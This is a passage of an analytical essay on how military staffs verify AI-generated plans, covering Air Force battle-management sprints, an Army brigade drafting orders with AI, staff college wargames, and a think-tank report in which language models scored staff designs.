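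Claude also said that some of the software's plans were not viable. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that relied on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. A reviewer could confirm that the weapon was available and in range but still miss the error, because catching it would require thinking of the weather, which the plan might not mention. Claude blamed the software's short development time and expected later versions to take such factors into account, but he thought a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

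The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) is more positive and describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. About 70 percent of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid, and a single change to the algorithm was projected to raise that share to more than 90 percent, which suggests that many of the errors had the same cause. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

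### DASH-3: 97 percent against 48

The third sprint, in September, started from the output of the second. Once someone has matched a weapon to a target, the battle manager has to add the supporting aircraft, jamming, refueling and timing that make the attack possible. Six companies and a military team built tools for this, and operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom worked on the problems.

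Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software generated courses of action in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output).

He qualified the comparison in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The 97 percent score was for one company's tool, and the Air Force hasn't published scores for the others. That company had adjusted the spreadsheets beforehand and translated the narrative documents into a form its software could use. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward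 an executable plan.

The conditions were also hard on the people. They had about 20 pages to read beforehand, then an hour to solve problems outside their normal training while the organizers deliberately kept them under pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. They worked with unclassified approximations of the networks and data they normally use. Unlike the software, they forgot or misremembered things they had read. An experienced staff working on a familiar problem would probably have done better than 48 percent, though a real war would also bring unfamiliar problems.

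The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so the organizers introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Claude's example of a subtle error in DASH-2 involved weather, so the 97 percent may be a poor guide to how often the tool would make that kind of mistake in a real operation.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, said some of the software's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. She may have used a different tool from the one that scored 97 percent, and a viable plan can still need work before a unit can carry it out. Either way, a person would have to finish these outputs, and the Air Force's published times don't show how long that takes.

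### Who judged the plans

Someone has to judge whether a plan is viable, which the essay on headquarters size in War on the Rocks explains as whether it could work within constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. The Air Force hasn't published its own criteria or said who applied them or how long the judging took. Breaking Defense reports only that the Air Force evaluated the plans. The 711th Human Performance Wing, an Air Force research unit, collected data on performance and workload in DASH-2, but the Department of War doesn't say that the wing judged the plans.

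In its request for proposals for DASH-3, a copy of which is on BidNet Direct, the Air Force said it wanted to find out how many decision opportunities the human-machine team would recognize or miss, how fast and accurate its decisions would be, and how confident the operator would feel in its solutions. SamSearch's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025) lists the same questions for DASH-2. The questions don't cover how long a person needs to check a plan or how many bad plans the person catches.

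Accuracy was supposed to measure the human-machine team's decisions, but the 97 percent appears to describe only the software's plans. The team's accuracy would be higher if operators rejected the bad plans, and lower if they rejected good plans and kept bad ones. Operators' confidence doesn't show which happened, because they can feel confident about a bad plan. In DASH-2, some tools gave reasons for their rankings, which made the battle managers more confident, but nobody reported whether it made them better at spotting errors.

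The Air Force also hasn't said how many plans it judged. If the best tool's 97 percent score came from 29 viable plans out of 30, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83 percent to almost 100. With 97 out of 100, the range would be about 91 to 99 percent. The top score among several tools also tends to overstate that tool's true rate, because some of its lead may be luck.

All of these results come from the officers running the program or from the Air Force's own publicity. Claude and Ohlund were both frank about the limits, but outsiders can't repeat the scoring or look at the 3 percent of plans that failed.

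### Checking ten plans at two minutes each

If a reviewer needs two minutes to check each COA, the software's ten take 20 minutes to check, longer than the 16 minutes people needed to write three. The break-even point is 96 seconds per COA. Two minutes is a light check, since the earlier calculation allowed that long for comparing a single claim with its source. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each of five things in every COA, such as fuel, range, timing, weather and route, would need 100 minutes for all ten.

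The staff could avoid much of that time if the commander needs only three workable plans. A reviewer could check the plans one by one and stop at the third workable one. This would take about six minutes on average if 97 percent of the plans were workable, and under nine minutes if only 70 percent were, assuming the reviewer judges each plan correctly. The software saves time as long as the staff doesn't feel obliged to read every plan it produces.

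If errors are independent and a share *v* of plans is viable, the chance that a batch of *n* plans includes at least one bad plan is 1 − *v*ⁿ. For ten plans and a viable share of 97 percent, that is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 percent.

| Plans | Share viable | Average number of bad plans | Chance of at least one bad plan | Time to check all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three by people | 48% | 1.6 | 89% | 6 minutes |
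| Ten by software | 70% | 3.0 | 97% | 20 minutes |
| Ten by software | 90% | 1.0 | 65% | 20 minutes |
| Ten by software | 97% | 0.3 | 26% | 20 minutes |

The 48 and 97 percent figures are from DASH-3. The two in between are roughly what one tool scored in DASH-2 and what its developers could have reached with the fix. The table uses them only to show how the arithmetic works.

Errors are probably correlated across plans. A tool that ignores clouds will make the same mistake in every plan that uses an infrared weapon that night. In the extreme case, either all ten plans share a flaw or none do. The chance that the batch contains a bad plan is then only 3 percent, but if it does, the commander has no good plan to use. Shared errors also make review easier, because a reviewer who finds the cloud problem in one plan can check the other nine for it almost at once.

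Choosing between plans can also favor bad ones. Suppose nine of ten plans include a refueling stop and take 90 minutes, while the tenth omits the stop by mistake and takes 60. A commander who wants the fastest plan will pick the one that can't work. If a bad plan always looked best, the commander would choose a bad plan in 26 percent of batches, compared with 3 percent when picking at random.

A company's tool produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or 300 per problem. At two minutes each, one person would need 200 hours to check them all. The tools ranked their recommendations, so a reviewer could read only the top one for each problem, which would take 40 minutes. But the ranking would go unchecked, and a tool that ignores clouds when it makes plans will probably also ignore them when it ranks the plans.

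The Air Force foresaw part of the problem. In its request for proposals for DASH-3, it wrote that the software would probably generate more courses of action than people could analyze by hand, and suggested displaying them as a hypergraph, a diagram in which one link can join several items. Such a diagram could show that eight of the ten plans depend on the same tanker, but not whether the tanker will have enough fuel.

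### Less checking or harder checking

The scores suggest that the software's plans need less checking than people's. If only 48 percent of a staff's plans were viable, reviewers would have to find and discard about 34 of every 35 bad ones before the remaining plans were as good as the software's unchecked output. People rarely check that well, especially when they are tired or rushed. On this reading, a commander with ten minutes should use them to check the people's plans, and a full human check of every software plan would lose most of the speed without removing many errors.

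The last few errors may instead be the hardest to find. When 97 percent of plans are sound, a reviewer goes through about 33 for each bad one, which takes over an hour at two minutes a plan, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The remaining errors would also probably be subtle, like the infrared weapon under cloud. Claude's team found such errors in DASH-2, but it hasn't said how long that took or whether a battle manager would have noticed them during a fight.

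The 48 percent score also raises doubts about the reviewers, because the people who would check the software's plans had just produced plans that failed about half the time on the same kind of problem. An airman who doesn't know what a jammer can do may not notice that the software has used it badly. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Checking a plan is usually easier than making one, because the reviewer has something concrete to test, but the experiments don't show how much easier it was.

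Both readings can be right, because the first is about how many plans are bad and the second is about how likely a reviewer is to catch a bad one. A headquarters could accept the software's plans with little checking when decisions are small and easy to reverse, and still need an expert to review an attack that it can't call back. The 97 percent figure doesn't help it decide which plans need an expert, because the Air Force hasn't said whether the failed plans would have wasted fuel or lost aircraft.

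Much of the checking may also have happened before timing began. The company with the best tool had people clean the spreadsheets and documents before its software used them, and nobody has published how long this took. An error in one missile's range at that stage could have made every plan that used the missile wrong in the same way. A headquarters that wants the same results would need someone to prepare and check its data continually during an operation, when the data change by the hour.

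Ohlund expects people's part in these decisions to shrink. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* quotes his distinction between two arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person helps work out the options. With a human on the loop, the computer makes and prioritizes all the recommendations, and the person makes some final decisions. The second arrangement takes less of the person's time but gives them fewer chances to notice that the computer has left out a good option or ranked a bad one too highly.

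### The 2026 sprints

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three decisions from the 2025 sprints in one experiment, called MASH. Tools from different companies passed their results to each other through software built by the Air Force Research Laboratory. One tool recommended what to do about a target, the next ranked the means of doing it, and the third added the supporting forces. Ohlund compared the battle manager to a staff officer who prepares options for a general, and said he wanted computers to do that work.

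Linking tools adds a new way for errors to spread. If each of three tools is right 97 percent of the time, and a mistake by any of them spoils the plan, only about 91 percent of the plans will be good. These figures are only an illustration, because the Air Force hasn't published a viability score for MASH. A reviewer who sees only the finished plan may not know which tool made a mistake.

*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, as saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking the week before, and completed five or six with the tool. That comes to roughly ten minutes per tasking. This is more useful than the eight-second figure because it appears to include the people's own time. Ten minutes would allow a two-minute check of each of five plans if the team did nothing else. But the figure is based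 on one officer's estimate, and his team had also had a week's practice.

The airmen and Space Force personnel in MASH also served as "expert evaluators" who tested the software's reasoning and reported its limitations to developers sitting behind them. This is the closest to an official answer about who judges the plans, but Henley doesn't say whether the evaluators also scored the plans. Ohlund later told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), that the data analysis was still under way and early trends matched the previous successes.

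Another two-week sprint followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. Companies built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action (COAs), according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Air Combat Command, 2026). This time, the Air Force Research Laboratory's software assessed each run as it happened, so that developers and operators could see what the tools had changed. The article says the software showed "process execution metrics" but gives no figures for accuracy, viability or time spent checking.

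Ohlund said the experiments were moving toward ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer and require operators to weigh trade-offs. Plans for such problems will be harder to score. Two experts can agree that a bomber will run out of fuel and still disagree about whether the target is worth the risk, so a single viability percentage will mean less, and a reviewer will need more than two minutes to form an opinion.

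## An Army brigade that drafted its orders with AI

In April 2026, officers of the Army's 3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division, used AI tools to write three operation orders at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where visiting brigades fight a resident opposing force. The officers devised the plans themselves, whereas in the Air Force sprints software devised the plans and people judged them.

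Two accounts come from inside the brigade. On April 24, three captains on its staff, Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie (2026), published *Artificial Staff, Human Command*, the Modern War Institute article that warns of "hidden confidence" in polished drafts. *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026) is the Army's transcript of the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, answering reporters' questions on June 25.

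### One order, hour by hour

When an order arrived from division, the staff fed it and its supporting documents into an AI tool that listed the tasks, constraints, command relationships and deadlines. Officers checked the list, and the brigade sent its battalions a warning order. The captains say this took no more than an hour, and Bell says it took less than half an hour. A separate tool drafted the mission analysis for the staff to correct. The plans officer then worked out the concept by hand, at the map, with the commander and the operations officer.

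In the twelfth hour, the plans officer put on a headset and talked through a defensive operation, from the terrain and routes to the phase lines and objectives. The intelligence and fire support officers added details from their fields. A transcription tool captured 20 minutes of this discussion. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade operation order in the Army's format. Each of the three orders took about 23 hours in all.

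That left about ten hours between the first draft and the finished order. By the Army's rule of thumb, a staff with 23 hours would spend roughly three and a half to four and a half hours producing the order, and would have the complete text only near the end. This staff had a full draft just past the halfway point. Neither account gives the time spent checking it. Bell said the staff spent a little over four hours war-gaming on average. If all of that came after the draft, about six hours remained for everything else.

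The brigade could have spent longer on its defense order. Bell said the order was ready 72 hours before the opposing force sent out its reconnaissance. Brigades at the center usually issue theirs at about the time the reconnaissance goes out. (Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) applies the 72 hours to the battalions' orders, but in the transcript Bell seems to mean the brigade's.) If the headquarters used 23 of 95 hours, it took about a quarter of the time. The one-third rule would have allowed it eight more hours, enough for several people to compare the order with its sources. Bell gave that time to the battalions, which put in all their planned obstacles, rehearsed, and then added more obstacles.

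### Four kinds of error

The captains report that section chiefs caught four kinds of error in the AI's output: wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines, invented names for control measures, and time-distance calculations off by 30 to 60 minutes. Reviewers need a different comparison to catch each kind. The captains warn that any of these errors could lead to friendly fire or a missed linkup.

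The brigade's battalions included 3rd Battalion, 187th Infantry, and 1st Battalion, 506th Infantry, which soldiers write as 3-187 and 1-506. A draft that combined them as 1-187 would look normal. A reviewer can compare each designation with the task organization, the part of the order that lists the units and whom each one works for. This won't reveal a swap between two listed battalions unless the reviewer also knows which one the plan gives the task to.

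To check phase lines, the reviewer needs the overlay, the drawing of control measures that goes on top of the map. The captains describe an order for a defense, in which the enemy crosses the lines in one direction and a counterattack crosses them in the other. The same document can correctly list the lines in either sequence, so the reviewer has to check which movement each sentence describes.

Invented control measures are easier to find, because a simple program can check every name in the draft against the division's order and the brigade's own overlay. The overlay is necessary because brigades draw lines of their own, so a name missing from the division's order may be legitimate.

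Time-distance figures take longest to check because the reviewer can't look them up and has to measure the route, choose a speed for the terrain and the light, and redo the calculation. During the rotation, 3-187 moved more than 17 kilometers around the opposing force without being detected. At 2 kilometers an hour, 17 kilometers takes eight and a half hours, and at 2.2 it takes about 46 minutes less. So a small difference in the assumed speed produces an error as large as those the captains found, even if the arithmetic is right.

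The captains give no checking times, so the quantities in this table are illustrative.

| Error | Compare with | Items in one order | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit designation | Task organization, then the scheme of maneuver | 60 | 15 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Inverted phase line | Overlay and direction of movement | 30 | 20 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Invented control measure | Division's order and brigade's overlay | 40 | 15 seconds | 10 minutes |
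| Wrong time-distance figure | Route, speed and a fresh calculation | 10 | 6 minutes | 60 minutes |

On these assumptions, one officer could check an order for all four in about an hour and a half, and the ten calculations would take nearly two thirds of that time. The lookups go faster than the two minutes per claim used earlier because the officer keeps one source open and checks all claims of the same kind together. But a check for known errors misses others, such as an omitted task.

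The captains don't explain how each error got in. The plans officer may have misspoken, the transcription tool may have garbled a name, or the drafting tool may have changed it. The transcript would help to sort this out, because anything in the draft that isn't in the transcript must have come from somewhere else. Twenty minutes of talk comes to about 3,000 words, which an officer can read in 15 minutes. But if the plans officer said "Cobalt" and meant "Amber", the transcript and the draft will agree, and an officer will find the mistake only by checking the map.

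DVIDS's *Two Divisions team on NGC2 transformation* (2026) describes exercises in which the 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions tested a new command and control network that could remove the need to copy data by hand. In the 25th's exercise, targeting data went from sensors to the fire direction center's software without anyone retyping it. Sergeant Major Kenneth Alexander of the division's artillery said this was "taking out the element of human error." The exercise concerned calls for fire, but a drafting tool could take unit designations and control measures from the division's data in the same way, which would make it less likely to invent them. Like any shared list, the data would need checking first.

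### Reviewers who had made the plan

The section chiefs were well placed to catch these errors because the staff had devised the plan themselves. The plans officer had drawn the concept with the commander, and the intelligence and fire support officers had helped explain it aloud less than an hour before the draft appeared, so anyone who had been in the room knew roughly what it should say.

The officers had in effect answered before they saw the AI's suggestion. Answering first helped people in the puzzle experiment reject bad advice but slowed them down. It took the brigade no extra time, since the officers had to make a plan anyway. It offers less protection for an annex that the 20-minute talk barely covered, because the annex's content has to come from somewhere else and its reviewer can't check it against memory.

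The staff had no such advantage with the division's order, which nobody at the brigade had written. The warning order went out within 30 to 60 minutes. The captains say the AI extracted tasks faster and with fewer errors than people scanning by hand, but they give no figures. If a division's order and annexes ran to 100 pages, six officers splitting them at two minutes a page would need 33 minutes, longer than Bell's half hour. If the tool missed a task, the officers would see nothing in its output to question.

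The intelligence picture was even harder to check. In ten days, drone sensors generated over 25,000 spot reports, or one every 35 seconds around the clock, and an AI bot built by the intelligence section processed them, as DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026) also reports. Checking them all at two minutes each would have taken 833 hours, or seven officers working 12-hour shifts on nothing else for all ten days. The officers made their plans by hand, but they relied partly on a picture of the enemy that nobody could have verified report by report. Neither Bell nor the captains mention anyone checking a sample.

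### Why officers made the courses of action

Bell and the captains agree that AI should not have developed the courses of action, but for different reasons. Bell told reporters that "large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space." The captains argue that a headquarters decides at this stage what is decisive, where to mass its forces and how much risk to take, and that these choices belong to the commander and a skilled staff. They call the AI's secondary role at this stage the most important finding of the rotation.

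The errors give Bell's reason some support. Inverted phase lines and bad time-distance figures are both mistakes about space, and the tools made them even though the officers had already devised the plan. But a later model might handle terrain well, and a brigade that had kept AI out of COA development only because of that weakness would then have no reason to keep it out. The captains' reason would still apply, and so would the effect on review, because section chiefs would be reading a plan that none of them had made.

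In July 2026, the Army Research Laboratory took part in a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California, with COA-GPT, a tool that generates and compares courses of action. Leaders can direct it by drawing on a shared map instead of describing terrain in words. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* presents it as a way to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but includes no figures on the quality of the tool's plans. Amar Marathe, who manages the program, said that conveying intent to machines across a distributed team is a major hurdle. The laboratory plans to study how generative AI changes the responsibilities of planning staffs.

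Units also differ over AI's role in the commander's intent. Bell said the intent was his responsibility and his staff couldn't use AI for it. The 2nd Cavalry Regiment built an AI persona of its commander, Colonel Neal, that imitates his expectations and decision-making style so that the staff can consult it when he isn't there. From the Green Notebook's *My Commander Is Available 24/7* describes the persona, called D6.1, as an extension of his leadership. It might help a junior officer spot a problem in a draft before the commander sees it. But it can't replace his approval of an order, because it doesn't include his latest decisions unless someone has entered them.

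### What the accounts leave out

All the evidence on the rotation comes from people who took part in it. Lajeunesse is the brigade's innovation officer as well as a planner, and Bell spent a year researching AI and lethal autonomous systems at Duke University before he took command. They know the subject but have a stake in the result. In their favor, the captains published a list of their tools' failures as well as reporting the speed.

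That list does not include how many errors the section chiefs caught, and nobody has said how many they missed. A backbrief or rehearsal might have exposed a wrong phase line that reached a battalion, but neither account mentions such a case.

A brigade could estimate how many errors it missed by having two officers review the same annex separately. If one finds eight errors and the other finds six, with four on both lists, the second officer caught half of the first one's errors and so probably caught about half of all the errors in the annex. Since the second officer found six, the total would be near 12. Together they found ten, so about two remain. More would remain if both officers tend to miss the same subtle errors.

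There is also no comparison brigade. The captains write that 23 hours is much faster than most brigade staffs manage at a training center, but they don't give other brigades' times. This brigade had spent a year building AI into its planning. Bell said the opposing force never located either of his command posts, which he had hardwired to cut their radio emissions and moved every 18 to 30 hours. A staff the enemy can't find will plan faster with or without AI. The main command post, which did most of the planning, also worked from an airfield for the first four days before moving into the exercise area. Neither account includes how much the section chiefs slept.

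The captains acknowledge that the tools ran in a "benign, connected, unclassified training environment." Commercial models that run in the cloud may be unreachable when an enemy is jamming the network, and careless use could expose classified information. Connecting tools in the field also takes a lot of work. In War on the Rocks' *The Last Mile of Pentagon Reform Runs Through the Brigade*, a soldier from another brigade, the 1st of the 82nd Airborne Division, writes that the brigade's paratroopers spent about 3,500 hours linking its sensors, targeting software and fire systems, and the result was still only partly digital. Those systems were for strikes, not for writing orders, but a staff that drafts with AI would depend on the same kinds of networks.

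### The four recommendations

The captains recommend banning unvalidated AI drafts of the commander's intent and putting controls in place before a brigade adopts the tools, such as a named validator for each class of product. They also recommend using AI aggressively to extract tasks when a mission arrives, draft the mission analysis, turn speech into orders, produce the orders and their supporting documents, and generate hard questions about the plan. They advise brigades to assume that connectivity will fail, find out which tools still work when it does, and rehearse planning without the tools.

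Read literally, the rule on the commander's intent would let an AI tool draft the intent as long as a person validated it. The brigade was stricter and did not use AI for the intent during the rotation. A commander who validates someone else's wording lacks the section chiefs' advantage of knowing the answer beforehand.

The captains don't say how validators should check a product or how long they should have. Their experience suggests choosing validators who were in the room when the plans officer talked through the concept. A headquarters that works around the clock would also need at least two validators for each class of product. With only one, drafts would wait or go out unchecked while that person slept.

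In live-fire training, Bell's teams, squads, platoons and companies did their first runs without digital systems and added them later. Neither account describes the staff practicing this way with an order. A staff that rehearsed without its network would have to practice reviewing as well as writing, because a section chief who can't open the division's order has nothing to compare a draft with. Printed copies of that order and its overlay would solve most of this problem.

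## Staff college exercises and wargames with AI planners

The brigade's section chiefs knew their fields and caught errors in a plan their own staff had made. Students at staff colleges often lack both advantages. These schools teach mid-career officers to plan for large headquarters, and instructors may put an artillery officer in charge of logistics for a fictional war. Since 2024, instructors at three American colleges have let students plan or wargame with AI. These instructors have published more about speed and enthusiasm than about mistakes.

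### Marine students and the fields they didn't know

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College held five planning exercises in the 2024–25 academic year and gave a few students a language model tool in four of them. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), written by a faculty member and a graduate of the college, describes the results. Its data came from student surveys and the vendor's record of how often students used the tool.

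Students used the AI tool most during mission analysis, less in the later steps, and more when working outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer said he was much keener on it when he had to play a sustainment or information planner, because he expected it to know the basics of an unfamiliar field better than the finer points of his own. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields, felt little need to ask the tool anything, and often found its answers redundant.

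Chapa and Cantu count this as a strength, since a novice gains more from general knowledge than an expert does. They don't draw the conclusion, but the same pattern is worrying for review, because students turned to the tool where they were least able to judge its answers. An artillery officer would probably notice a wrong range for a howitzer but might accept a wrong rate of fuel consumption for a tank battalion. The answers that specialists called redundant were the safest, because a specialist who already knows the answer checks it just by reading it.

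Mission analysis may be a relatively safe stage at which to take that risk, because the team is collecting ideas and can easily drop a bad suggestion. A wrong fact does more harm, because the staff may carry it into every later step. The officer might also have guessed worse without the tool.

The surveys can't separate the effect of specialty from other influences. Staffs were much larger in the last exercise, so students had more colleagues to ask, and Chapa and Cantu found that students often turned to each other instead of the tool. The few who kept using it in the later steps reported better answers, perhaps because they had learned to write better prompts. But the students rated the answers themselves, and some may have been rating answers in fields they didn't know. In the aircraft experiment, cadets who were better at the task were also harder to mislead, which fits the inference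 but doesn't prove it for staff work.

Chapa and Cantu want planning teams to compare their work with AI output at set points, such as mission analysis, comparison of courses of action and risk assessment. A team that wrote down its own view before reading the AI's would be using a method similar to the one that helped people reject bad advice in the puzzle experiment. A team lead could also have a relevant specialist read each answer, even if someone else had asked the question.

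### A thousand words in ninety seconds

On November 12, 2025, 32 officers at the Army's Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, wargamed a campaign in the Indo-Pacific with an AI agent as umpire. Six instructors and students from the college describe the exercise in *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The officers worked in two groups of 16, which had spent three days developing their courses of action.

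In each turn, the staff sections entered their units' tasks and locations in a spreadsheet, and an operator passed these to the agent. The agent returned an account of 800 to 1,200 words covering losses on both sides, new positions, fuel stocks and what the enemy had revealed. The officers then huddled for 60 to 90 seconds to question the agent and correct its results before the next turn.

The groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams without AI completed one or two. The six report a fivefold gain. If nine is the total for both groups, as their wording suggests, each group ran four or five turns, two to five times as many as a team without AI. They also equate the nine turns with 900 manual ones, on the grounds that the agent's results for each turn drew on hundreds of random trials. A language model can write a plausible spread of results without running any trials,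 and the six don't say whether the agent ran them.

At 200 words a minute, the agent's account takes four to six minutes to read, so officers can't have read it in full during the 90-second huddle. They may have read it during the rest of the turn, which lasted 15 to 25 minutes. Each turn also produced 100 to 200 data points. If 16 officers had divided them up and spent the whole huddle checking them, each would have had about 7 to 14 seconds per point, which is long enough to notice that a number looks odd but not to look it up.

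The officers still caught many problems. They corrected overly optimistic loss estimates, raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated the density of enemy missile salvos, stopped logistics sites from moving without orders, and restored the agent's background information when it ran out of working memory. They checked the results of missile attacks against tables of hit probabilities that the college had loaded into the agent beforehand.

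Most of these errors favored the officers' own side or broke a rule of the game, and officers who had worked on the plan for three days were well placed to notice both kinds. A wrong but plausible fuel figure would have been much harder to spot. The six don't report how many errors the officers missed, and they had no answer key to check against.

In the sixth turn, the agent also identified a serious fuel shortage at a staging base that the sustainment planners had missed. The groups with AI identified 40 percent more risks and possible branches than the others. Playing more turns would help any team find more risks, so the comparison doesn't show how much the agent contributed. But the fuel shortage suggests that agents could be useful for flagging problems, because an officer can check one warning against the supply figures in minutes.

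Senior observers thought the final plans were comparable to those of an experienced theater headquarters. The six don't say how long the observers spent reading the plans or whether they knew which teams had used AI.

### Asking the same model again

*Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by an instructor and two students at the same college, describes another trial. They had an AI agent judge the outcome of each turn in a wargame of two courses of action. The agent based its judgments on Army manuals, the operation order and handbooks on both forces. The paper doesn't give the number of participants.

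In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down an enemy force of more than five. The agent's result left the battalion at 75 percent of its combat power and the enemy at 40 percent. The staff thought this was far too optimistic and asked the agent to explain. The agent cited the air support, attack helicopters and artillery available to the battalion. The staff then reran the turn with weaker support.

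| Support in the rerun | Friendly combat power left |
|---|---|
| Full support (original result) | 75% |
| Weak close air support, effective artillery | 70% |
| Weak artillery, effective close air support | 65% |
| Weak close air support and artillery | 55% |

The three authors concluded that the agent's logic was sound and that the planners had underrated their own support. They may be right, but the reruns show only that the agent's results moved in a sensible direction. A model that overstated the battalion's strength by 20 points every time would have passed the same test. An officer could have checked the results independently by working through the doctrinal tables by hand, but the authors don't mention anyone doing this. A reviewer who questions an agent about its own draft annex has the same problem, because a consistent explanation can still rest on a wrong figure.

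The trial clearly exposed a bias toward the friendly side. For the first course of action, the staff gave the agent a detailed list of every friendly action, and the results kept favoring that side. For the second, they ran two agents side by side, one with detailed instructions and one with only the main effort and key tasks. The staff found the results from the agent with fewer instructions far more realistic, though their own judgment was the only standard.

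A reviewer who saw only the finished result couldn't have detected this, because the wording of the request caused it. If a headquarters kept the prompt with each draft, the reviewer could at least see whether the agent had received a one-sided account. Running two versions shows more but doubles the reading.

The authors call the human "gut check" the ultimate arbiter of realism, but in their main example they decided the gut check was wrong. A staff needs something other than confidence to settle such a disagreement. For combat power or movement times, this is usually a calculation that someone can repeat.

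### The Army War College games

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) open *AI Command and Staff* with a scene, labeled as fiction, in which a lieutenant colonel in a command post in Europe has 60 seconds to approve a strike that an AI system recommends. The scene is not evidence of how real officers behave. The article also describes two real exercises from July 2025, which Wilcox and Metcalf call anecdotal evidence.

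In a game on July 18, officers on a course for theater army staffs planned an operation in the Pacific. One team had Donovan, an AI system from Scale AI, on a classified network. Instructors discouraged the team from using it at the outset, but the players asked it for solutions as soon as they could. Its first plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this after 30 minutes of play, and even then one of them said, "The machine said it was okay."

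Wilcox and Metcalf attribute the delay to anchoring, which also seems to have misled people in the puzzle experiment. The instructors' early restriction evidently didn't prevent it, perhaps because the team hadn't yet settled on a plan of its own. Before play began, nobody seems to have made the simple check of comparing the forces and supplies in the plan with those available. In a real operation, those 30 minutes might come after the order had gone out. Wilcox and Metcalf don't report how many people played, or how long players without AI took to find flaws in their own plans.

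On July 1, new Army strategists had to propose a US policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor the AI mentioned Taiwan. The lead facilitator noticed, because he had seen the topic disappear from student proposals since it became less prominent in the news. The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they hadn't simply accepted its view.

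Wilcox and Metcalf argue from the missing topic that language models have a limit better prompts can't overcome. They say the models work by induction, predicting from past examples, whereas command requires abduction, which they define as inference about situations without precedent. The example supports this argument poorly, because a Chinese crisis that involves Taiwan has plenty of precedent in anything a model would have learned from, and the students, who can reason about new situations, left it out too. The omission shows more directly that an AI may fail to raise what its users have forgotten, and that a reviewer needs knowledge from outside the draft to see the gap.

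An earlier game, in May 2025, was the first classified wargame to test such a system on war plans for a theater army, according to Barry and Wilcox's *Centaur in Training*. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that when players needed movement times, Donovan guessed them instead of calculating them. A reviewer could find such errors by doing the calculation. Donovan was also weak at geography and couldn't recall earlier work unless users managed its memory.

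A guessed movement time looks the same as a calculated one, so the reviewer has to redo the calculation, which was also the slowest check in the brigade's orders. Connecting Donovan to a program that calculates routes would remove much of this work, but Wilcox and Pfaff write that the government's contract paid for licenses and not for further development, so Donovan didn't improve. They don't say how many of its movement times were wrong or whether any got into a plan.

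### Models that graded staff designs

Wilcox and Metcalf were partly responding to Jensen and Strohmeyer's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The report proposes three ways to organize a smaller staff around AI agents. The Networked Staff keeps today's sections and gives each an agent. In the Relational Staff, a commander chooses between plans from competing groups of agents. In the Adaptive Staff, a small team refines plans with agents in a continuous loop. According to the official summary, the Adaptive Staff is the most effective and resilient of the three.

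Three AI models (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) scored the staff designs against three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a missile and air strike, and a landing. In the winter of 2024, three workshops of about ten experienced officers each discussed what the models had written, but no officers planned an operation with any of these staffs. Jensen and Strohmeyer describe the results as "only illustrative" and call for years of experiments.

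| Average score | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Missile and air strike | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Overall, as published | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |
| Overall, recalculated from the rows above | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.23 |

The Adaptive Staff's published average of 4.39 doesn't match its three scores. The average would be right if its score for the landing were 4.70, which would put it first in every campaign, as the report's key findings claim. But the appendix puts the Relational Staff first in the landing, so at least one of the figures is wrong. The Adaptive Staff leads overall either way. Recalculating the average takes less than a minute, but a reader skimming the table has no reason to do it.

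The paper tests whether the differences between the designs are statistically significant, using 90 scores for each design. The scores came from repeated runs of the same three models, so the test measures how consistently the models rated the designs, not how well real staffs would perform. The models had also helped develop the designs. The paper lists as a key finding that smaller staffs produced more workable options faster than large traditional ones, but it scored only the three new designs.

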